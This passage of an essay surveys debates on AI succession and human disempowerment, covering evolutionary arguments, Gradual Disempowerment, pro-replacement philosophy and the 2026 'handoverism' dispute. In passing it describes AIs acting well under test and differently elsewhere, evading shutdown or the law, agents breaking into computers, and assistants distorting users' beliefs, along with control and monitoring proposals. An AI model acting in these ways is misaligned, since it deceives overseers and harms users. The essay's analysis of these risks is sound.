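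He concludes that only a "singleton" could control this kind of evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single highest decision-making power, such as a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. It could use resources for things other than growth without being overtaken, because it would have no outside competitors.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that a power that grows more slowly will disappear. A smaller power can survive if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Bostrom himself says humane minds might also survive by joining what turns out to be the winning side in a war and obtaining a permanent guarantee of safety, but he replies that such an alliance would itself be a singleton, reached by a destructive and dangerous route. He also acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent,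 and that nobody knows whether the futures he fears are the likely ones.

### When selection works on machines

Moravec's and Bostrom's arguments both rely on natural selection, which does not require genes or living things. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies it to AI using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. There must also be enough generations for the result to matter.

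If types A and B multiply by factors a and b in each generation, then after n generations

ratio of A to B = ratio at the start × (a/b)ⁿ

With a 1 percent advantage, a type that starts as one in a million needs about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. That is 35,000 years for humans, but less than four years for minds that copy themselves daily. If it multiplied twice as fast as its rivals, 20 generations would be enough.

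| Condition | Designed minds that can copy their goals exactly |
|---|---|
| Variation | Different owners and uploads start with different goals. Exact copying adds no new ones, but learning and redesign can. |
| Inheritance | Stronger than in any living thing. |
| Differences in success | Likely while minds compete for computing; weak if one authority allocates it. |
| Enough generations | Possible within weeks for copied minds; much slower for AI models that take months to build. |

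Exact copying stops new kinds of mind from appearing by accident, but it doesn't stop competition among the kinds that already exist. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. If they were uploaded along with everyone else, exact copying would preserve their ambition just as it would preserve other people's kindness.

Selection also acts on what minds do, which can differ from what they want. An upload that loves music could work without a break while the competition lasted and go back to music afterwards. Its goals would survive, though an observer might see no sign of them. But if the competition never ended, the upload would keep wanting music and never return to it.

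### Constitutions and locked-in goals

Moravec proposed that each of his Exes would keep a constitution to counter constant change. In his 1994 talk, he says they would rarely alter it because they could not predict all the effects of changing their basic character, so they would trust principles that had worked for a long time. Some human traits might then survive because the Exes would not risk removing them.

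This seems to conflict with his argument about the simulated body, which uploads discard as soon as it takes too many resources. Both could be true if minds keep only the traits that help them trade. They would probably stay honest, but they might stop enjoying walks in the rain.

Constitutions also slow selection but don't stop it. If an Ex redesigned itself daily and changed its constitution in one redesign out of a thousand, the constitution would still change about every three years.

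A stronger answer is to settle the goals early and prevent any later change. Copying errors are easy to detect, since a standard 256-bit checksum would miss only about one random error in 10⁷⁷. Growth and learning are harder to control, because a mind can acquire new preferences while its original code stays intact. Bostrom suggests that an upload could appoint an earlier copy of itself to approve its changes and reverse any that the copy would not have wanted. But the copy would have to judge a mind that had become cleverer than itself, and waiting for approval would slow the upload down.

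For space colonies, where rivals could race one another for new territory, Bostrom proposes giving every settler a basic desire to obey the original laws and to pass that desire on. He wants the checks to improve until the chance of failure approaches zero. Even then, the expected total number of rebels could grow without limit if the number of settlers keeps growing. If each generation doubled in size, for example, the chance of failure per settler would have to fall by more than half each time to prevent this. The loyal majority might be able to contain a few rebels, but not if the rebels multiplied faster than the majority did.

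Early lock-in would preserve whatever goals were dominant at the time, including bad ones. It would also have to happen before competition had determined which goals those were.

### Breeding machines

Hendrycks expects selection to make AIs selfish, meaning that they spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. In one example, a company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI then has more options than rival AIs and wins business from them. An AI also spreads more easily if it seems useful or is hard to switch off. He proposes designing AIs with better motives, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

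In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but reply that these are only a minimum, and that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent designers direct more of it. Engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival products, so AI does not develop through small accidents inherited along separate family lines. In a talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares this to dog breeding. People chose friendly, obedient dogs, and buyers may likewise choose helpful AIs even when companies compete fiercely.

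This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish machines. But breeders can select only for what they can observe. An owner can observe a dog for years, whereas an AI might learn to behave well during tests and differently elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich also except AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, which they agree could be very dangerous. Moravec's orphaned companies in space would fit that description.

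In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry restates the reply and treats as a separate argument instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to survive and gain resources to achieve it. Boudry considers the argument's assumptions contested, but a reply about evolution cannot refute it, because the argument would apply even to a machine that had not evolved.

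Domestication is much less comforting for uploads. If employers bred copied people as farmers breed animals, they might choose workers who never complained, grew bored or wanted to leave. These workers would be friendly and obedient, but competition would still have removed human traits.

### Losing influence without uploading

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could push people aside even if nobody uploads their mind and no AI tries to seize power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long. If AI does the work, the systems no longer need people, and voting and buying have less influence too.

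Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent. A company that replaced its staff and managers with AI could undercut one that didn't, and a state that relied on AI could outcompete its neighbours. People might at first stay rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

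Culture could change in the same way. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. If AIs could keep such an ideology going by themselves, it could survive the loss of its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society could rescue another. A government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income would become the kind of petrostate that Binder feared. In both this scenario and Bostrom's, institutions that keep a place for people lose to those that don't, but this one requires no new kind of mind.

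Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People would notice what was happening, organise and fight back, perhaps long before the machines were capable enough to replace them. The mere expectation of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

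Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Jedlička is right that either side could win, but timing matters because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. An upheaval could also bring to power a government that automates its army and police first.

The idea is still hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it clearly, even in the narrower case of military AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a flowchart in which AI adoption leads to job losses, which leave people unable to afford to live. The flowchart describes the scenario but does not show how likely it is.

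The largest related study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. The researchers used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce up to 100,000 such conversations daily. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and made remarks like "it wasn't me".

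Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, though this may partly reflect a change in who was giving ratings. Users also rated these conversations above average, so companies that train their assistants to please people in the short term may be selecting for assistants that weaken people's judgement.

The study comes partly from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't measure whether people are losing influence over companies or governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Wages could be a misleading measure, because in the paper's simplified model they rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can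 do everything.

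## Whether machines would be worthy successors

Moravec was content for machines to take humanity's place, even if nothing human survived in them. Others have since defended succession with arguments of their own. Both the defenders and their critics often run together four claims:

- Succession is inevitable.
- It is permissible, so people would do nothing wrong by letting it happen.
- It is desirable, because the world would be better for it.
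- People should hasten it.

The claims that machine succession is inevitable, permissible, or desirable each need their own support. Everyone will die, but that doesn't make it permissible to kill anyone. Someone can also think succession would eventually be desirable and still want to delay it, since a successor developed in a hurry might turn out worse than one developed carefully.

### Who makes which claim

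Moravec nearly made all four. In *Mind Children* he expected the machines to seek their own fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Ten years later, in *Robot*, he wrote that people should give the machines "every advantage".

The views of Google co-founder Larry Page are known only through other people's accounts. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a long argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. He accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating minds as inferior because they were made of silicon. Musk has often repeated the story and cites the argument as one reason he helped found OpenAI.

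Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called *AI Succession* in Shanghai in 2023. He urged his audience to prepare for succession and not to fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide the matter for everyone.
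2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because countries can hold back a technology without a common government. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has yet confirmed the birth of a cloned human. But human cloning offers little profit compared with AI. The fourth reason fits the history of species better than the history of societies, whose rulers are seldom their cleverest members. Even if Sutton's argument works, it concludes only that power would pass to AI or to augmented humans, which leaves open whether humanity would be succeeded or transformed.

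Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it determine the future. He wants it to be conscious and to keep discovering new powers and new kinds of value. He doesn't think a race between companies is likely to produce such a being, so he favours international coordination to slow the race.

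The philosopher Derek Shiller went furthest in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that if people could make artificial creatures with much better lives than their own, without sacrificing much, they should engineer their own extinction so that the creatures can have the planet's resources. He does not claim that this is inevitable.

Robin Hanson takes the more modest view that AIs are humanity's descendants, and that people have no more reason to fear them than to fear their own distant biological descendants, who would also be strange and powerful.

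| | Inevitable? | Permissible? | Desirable? | Hasten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Very nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Page, as others report | The natural next step | Yes | Yes | At least don't restrain it |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | He encourages people to see it that way | At least don't resist it |
| Faggella | In the long run | If the successor is worthy | If the successor is worthy | No |
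| Shiller | No claim | If the creatures live much better | If the creatures live much better | Once people can make them |
| Hanson | Likely | Yes | No worse than other descendants | He opposes slowing AI down |

### The case for replacement

Shiller's argument can be extended to cover achievement as well as welfare:

1. An outcome is good to the extent that those who live in it live well or achieve worthwhile things.
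2. Machines could live better and achieve more than humans with the same resources.
3. Belonging to the human species is not in itself a reason to count for more.
4. People should bring about a much better outcome when the cost to them is small.
5. So people should make way for the machines.

The second premise is plausible if machines can have lives at all. Humanity uses about 2,400 watts per person, counting industry, transport and heating. Current AI servers would need about 30 watts to do as much computing as Moravec estimates the brain does, so one person's share of energy could run 80 machine minds. If each had a life as good as a human one, replacing people with them would multiply total welfare by 80.

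But the multiplier is worth nothing if the machines aren't conscious. No test can yet settle whether a machine is conscious, and competition might favour unconscious minds. Someone who cares more about achievement than welfare could reply that a machine's proof of a great theorem would be valuable even if nobody understood it. Few people find that convincing when they picture a universe full of such proofs and no one to enjoy them.

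Making machines also doesn't require removing people. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Machines in space could use all the rest and leave humans where they are. The two would conflict only if both had to live on Earth, as in Shiller's version, or if the machines also took the light that reaches Earth.

A person who wants as much welfare as possible would want all available energy used to run machine minds. The sunlight that Earth absorbs could run about 4 × 10¹⁵ minds at 30 watts each, nearly half a million for every person alive. But by the same reasoning, those minds should be replaced as soon as somebody invents a more efficient model, so no human or machine would have a secure claim to go on living. Keeping people alive would also take few resources and protect against the possibility that the machines feel nothing, in which case humans and other animals would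 be the only beings left for whom anything matters.

The fourth premise is that the harm to people must be small. The gentlest method would be for everyone to stop having children, but this works only if almost everyone agrees. Suppose 1 percent of people refuse and have three children per couple, and their descendants do the same. Each generation would be 1.5 times as large as the last, and the population would return to its present size after about 11 generations, or some three centuries. To complete the extinction, somebody would have to force the rest to comply, and the harm to them would no longer be small.

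So far nobody has asked people whether they consent to being replaced, and the companies that build advanced AI are making the relevant choices. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) argues that American voters and their representatives should take power back from those companies. A vote would be a great improvement, but it's hard to see how a majority that agreed to its own replacement could also agree on behalf of those who voted against it.

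Some philosophers reject the first step of the argument for succession. They hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and a machine that is never built loses nothing. On that view, there is no duty to create happy machines or happy human children. If everyone freely chose not to have children, the end of humanity might therefore wrong no one. The view counts against the claim that succession is desirable, but not against the claim that it is permissible.

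### Is it prejudice to side with humans?

Page's word "speciesist" comes from the debate over how to treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in the 1970s by arguing that a given amount of suffering matters equally regardless of the sufferer's species, just as it does regardless of a person's race. If machines can suffer, then by the same principle it would be prejudice to ignore their suffering because they are made of silicon.

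Musk could accept all this and still want humanity to survive. Parents can care most about their own children without believing that other children matter less to the world. In his posthumous 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thinks the right question to ask a human who agreed to help them is "Which side are you on?" Williams argues that loyalty to humanity doesn't need to be justified from the standpoint of the universe.

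Loyalty can't justify everything, since slave owners appealed to it too. Parents may feed their own children first, but not by stealing another child's food. By that standard, people may refuse to make way for machines, but they may not create conscious machines and then mistreat them. The best way to avoid the conflict may be to wait to create conscious machines until people know how to live alongside them.

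Another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, gave a reason for keeping humanity that doesn't depend on loyalty. He argued that people should value some things for themselves and not only for how much value they contain. A college willing to swap its old buildings for slightly better ones every year doesn't value the buildings themselves. Cohen did not think this reason outweighs every possible improvement, so it counts much more strongly against replacing humanity with somewhat happier machines than with machines whose lives would be a thousand times as good.

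### Parents and children

Moravec, Sutton and Hanson all describe AIs as offspring. The comparison fits in some ways. Engineers train language models on centuries of human writing, so the models inherit knowledge and habits of speech much as children do. Good parents also accept that their children may surpass them and live by other values.

Parents grow old whether or not they have children, but humanity renews itself in every generation. When Moravec compares humanity to aged parents who quietly fade away, he therefore assumes the point in dispute, that humanity's time is over anyway. If people fade because machines have taken their place, the machines are more like grown children who force their parents out of the house.

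Children are also born with a human nature that nobody had to design, so they grow attached to people, get bored and feel guilty. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018) that AI resembles the corporations people create at least as much as the children they raise. He thought it was just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and making its own kind of profit as to imagine automated children doing so and making their own kind of art.

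Hanson replied to such worries in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He argues that human values have changed enormously and will keep changing, so even without AI, our descendants would have values that would shock us. Anyone who accepts those descendants but rejects AIs, he suggests, is only favoring a familiar kind of body.

One answer is to object to both, as some people do. Bostrom wanted a single world authority partly to stop that kind of drift. Another answer is that human change has so far stayed within limits. A medieval farmer and a modern programmer disagree about religion, marriage and politics, but both love their children, dread pain and enjoy music. A designed mind might share none of this. But Hanson is right that the limits would not last if people redesigned themselves.

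### If one value goes missing

In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument that different values would be disastrous. Human values have many parts, and he argued that losing one could spoil all the others. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. He compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to the person they wanted.

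Yudkowsky would welcome strange minds that lived rich lives, even without human bodies, but he argues that such minds won't come about by default. Neither he nor Faggella would hand the universe to whatever machine happens to win, but they disagree over what would make a successor worthy. Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit its values in detail from human ones, while Faggella hopes for values that humans can't yet conceive. Faggella's standard gives people little basis for deciding whether a particular machine is worthy.

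Value may be less like a telephone number, which fails if one digit is wrong, than like a recipe, in which a missing ingredient often makes the dish only a little worse. If so, an imperfect successor could still be a good one. Human cultures differ in many of their values and can still recognise one another's lives as worth living, and somebody with no sense of humour can live well. Nobody knows which comparison is closer for minds that can rebuild themselves and pursue a goal to its extreme.

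Language models have weakened a different part of the case. They can discuss human values in detail, so engineers don't have to write down every value. But a model can describe a value without acting on it. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, though they could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

### Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Moravec and Kurzweil and was horrified. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000, he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He thought it likely that "the robots would in no sense be our children". Building a nuclear bomb takes a government's resources, but he feared building the new technologies would take only knowledge, and that they could copy themselves. He proposed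 giving up research in the most dangerous areas.

Kurzweil asked whether Joy would tell millions of cancer patients that nobody would develop new treatments because someone might misuse the science. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people take up technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision for leaving out the social forces that slow and redirect inventions. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on advanced AI would fail because researchers could easily hide their work.

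McGinnis's objection is now weaker in one respect, because the most capable AI comes from enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a programmer with a laptop. The objection would regain its force if researchers learned to build such systems with far less hardware. Kurzweil's objection works against a ban on whole sciences, but it does not show that curing cancer requires a successor to humanity.

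### Why the idea appeals

Several critics try to explain why people find succession attractive. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who led the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people who build AI, or who expect it soon, may be uncomfortable because they believe it could destroy humanity but also want to think well of themselves and the future. The idea that replacement is natural, heroic or unavoidable relieves that discomfort, so he expects it to spread whether or not it is true. He also expects such ideologies to multiply as AI advances.

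Kulveit accepts that this doesn't refute the idea. People also have obvious motives for believing that humans deserve to stay in charge. But his account gives a reason to be more suspicious when people who believe succession is inevitable earn their living by bringing it closer.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the wider ideology in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the race to build general AI back to twentieth-century eugenics, which also aimed to replace existing people with better ones. Part of this history is undisputed, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

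An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, however, and the label covers people who disagree about the main question. Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, has campaigned for years to stop the development of superintelligence. Torres answers that many of these people would welcome a successor to humanity if it were the right one. Torres therefore distinguishes extinction in which humans leave successors from extinction in which they leave none. Someone who says they want to prevent human extinction may mean only the second kind.

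Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who spent time among the roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, the believer feels trapped in a corrupt world and expects a perfect one to arrive soon and to enter it in a new, purified body. In the modern version, the body is a machine or a simulation, and evolution rather than God guarantees the result.

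Kurzweil had already answered that his expectations rest on understanding technological trends, not on faith. He also gives dates, so others can check his predictions, and some have come true. Still, Moravec kept moving his dates for human-level machines later without changing the outcome he predicted, which also happens in religious movements whose dates pass. The comparison with religion fits least well on the fate of believers, because an apocalypse promises them salvation, while Moravec expected even those who entered the machine to stop being human.

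### The dispute over "handoverism"

In late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about the related question of whether people should let AI take charge of society. Critics call a plan to do so "handoverism".

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture and published in Hyperdimensional, he imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can. As in *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition pushes human managers to step aside, and people lose their primacy even though no machine rebelled and no owner wanted this to happen.

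Ball thinks many people in the industry silently assume that this will happen. Some believe it would be good, while others dislike it but can't imagine an alternative that would hold up against superintelligent machines. The two groups share only the first of the four claims.

Ball calls himself a "human chauvinist" and argues that humans should come first because they built civilisation and it belongs to them. This argument is weak because nearly all the people who built it are dead, and machines trained on the written record could also be called their heirs, a reply Ball anticipates. His better argument is that people should not lose their standing because a machine has better judgement, just as a citizen does not lose theirs because a neighbour does. But this only protects each person's right to a say. Humanity could still lose control if machines also became citizens, because they could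 copy themselves and outvote everyone.

According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball suggested three remedies: not building the most dangerous kinds of system, restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Salient objects that this could create a monopoly that probably includes Ball's own employer. That is a serious problem for a plan to keep power in human hands, because very few people might hold that power.

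Sam Altman took the same side in early November, writing that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress, according to the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

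Three days later the news site Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that the opposite view was common at Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the claim as a consensus among some employees that humans will and should safely hand over authority. Anthropic disputed this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He has long argued for democratic control of AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as writing that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He would reject rule by AI even if it were more efficient, for the sake of legitimacy and self-determination.

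The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports Amodei's denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In February he said that people would really want AI to take over where lives or safety are at stake. That remark fits a distinction he draws in the denial between governing people and doing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and would order humans around, but predicting this doesn't mean he wanted it.

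The distinction is clear for any single task, but it becomes less clear as the tasks add up. People in Ball's imaginary company hand over research, then contracts, then investment. Each step makes sense, and no one hands over the government. Amodei names one task he would limit, building new AI. He does not think Claude could safely build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision. Yet Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September. Writing code under supervision differs from directing the work, but supervision becomes harder as the machine writes more of the code.

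The writer Zvi Mowshowitz believes Amodei's denial but thinks it misses the main difficulty. On his blog, thezvi, he argues that most AI leaders know a handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

Mowshowitz discusses two researchers who reject handover. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disavows what Ball described. At OpenAI in 2023, Leike helped launch a project to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Avoiding handover this way is difficult, because people have to be able to check the research that AI does to keep AI under control. Amodei himself warns that they may not be able to trust it.

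Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others. These AIs would have to stay far enough ahead that no misaligned AI could endanger the world. Mowshowitz reports that Barak accepts this will fail on the current path. The plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

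OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, a position surprisingly close to Joy's proposal of 2000.

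The limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is useful for comparing models on the same text, but it can't show how far a model exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse at predicting the next word than quite small language models, which were far less capable than people at almost everything else.

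OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that monitoring is getting harder because advanced models may do more of their computing without writing out their reasoning. The proposal also doesn't bind other companies, and OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It answers Mowshowitz only if the companies agree on a limit low enough to keep people in control and then stick to it.

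### Losing control without dying out

None of these people proposed that humanity should die out. Someone who favours a handover may hope that the machines will make everybody healthy and rich. Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", and humans in that position could still live very comfortably. Samuel Butler made almost the same comparison in 1863.

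The difference between a handover and extinction matters morally because a handover need not kill anyone or prevent anyone from having children. A handover can also be partial and, unlike extinction, reversible. For example, a city could let AI run its traffic lights and take back control the next year.

But a complete handover would still be succession in the sense that humans would no longer influence events, and their survival would depend on the machines' goodwill. People who had handed over everything could not take it back if the machines' goals changed. So someone who thinks extinction unacceptable can still take a large risk of it by supporting a handover. In Shiller's proposal, by contrast, people would stay in control to the end and use that control to bring about their own extinction.

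One practical safeguard is to measure how far a handover has gone. The safety organisation Apollo Research has called for the government to get reports on how far companies have automated AI development. Such reports would make it harder for a handover to happen without anybody deciding on it, though they would not stop one.

### What people say they want

Pollsters have mostly asked about the speed and danger of AI, not about succession. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 Americans by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

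In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 63 percent of American respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI. Faggella's worthy successor would have to be both. Most Americans therefore seem to oppose creating anything that could qualify, though opinions can change quickly when few people have thought much about a technology.

People's views on extinction also depend on the future they have in mind. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was a greater loss than the step from zero to 80. When the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise go on to a wonderful future, about three quarters thought so. The researchers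 did not ask whether a wonderful future of machines would count.

Researchers' wishes are less clear, because surveys usually collect forecasts, which don't show how many researchers would object to the outcome. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, for example, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

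Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about what AI will do and about cause and effect, and less about values. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5 percent of the value judgements in the whole collection, so some of the apparent agreement about values may come from those inferences.
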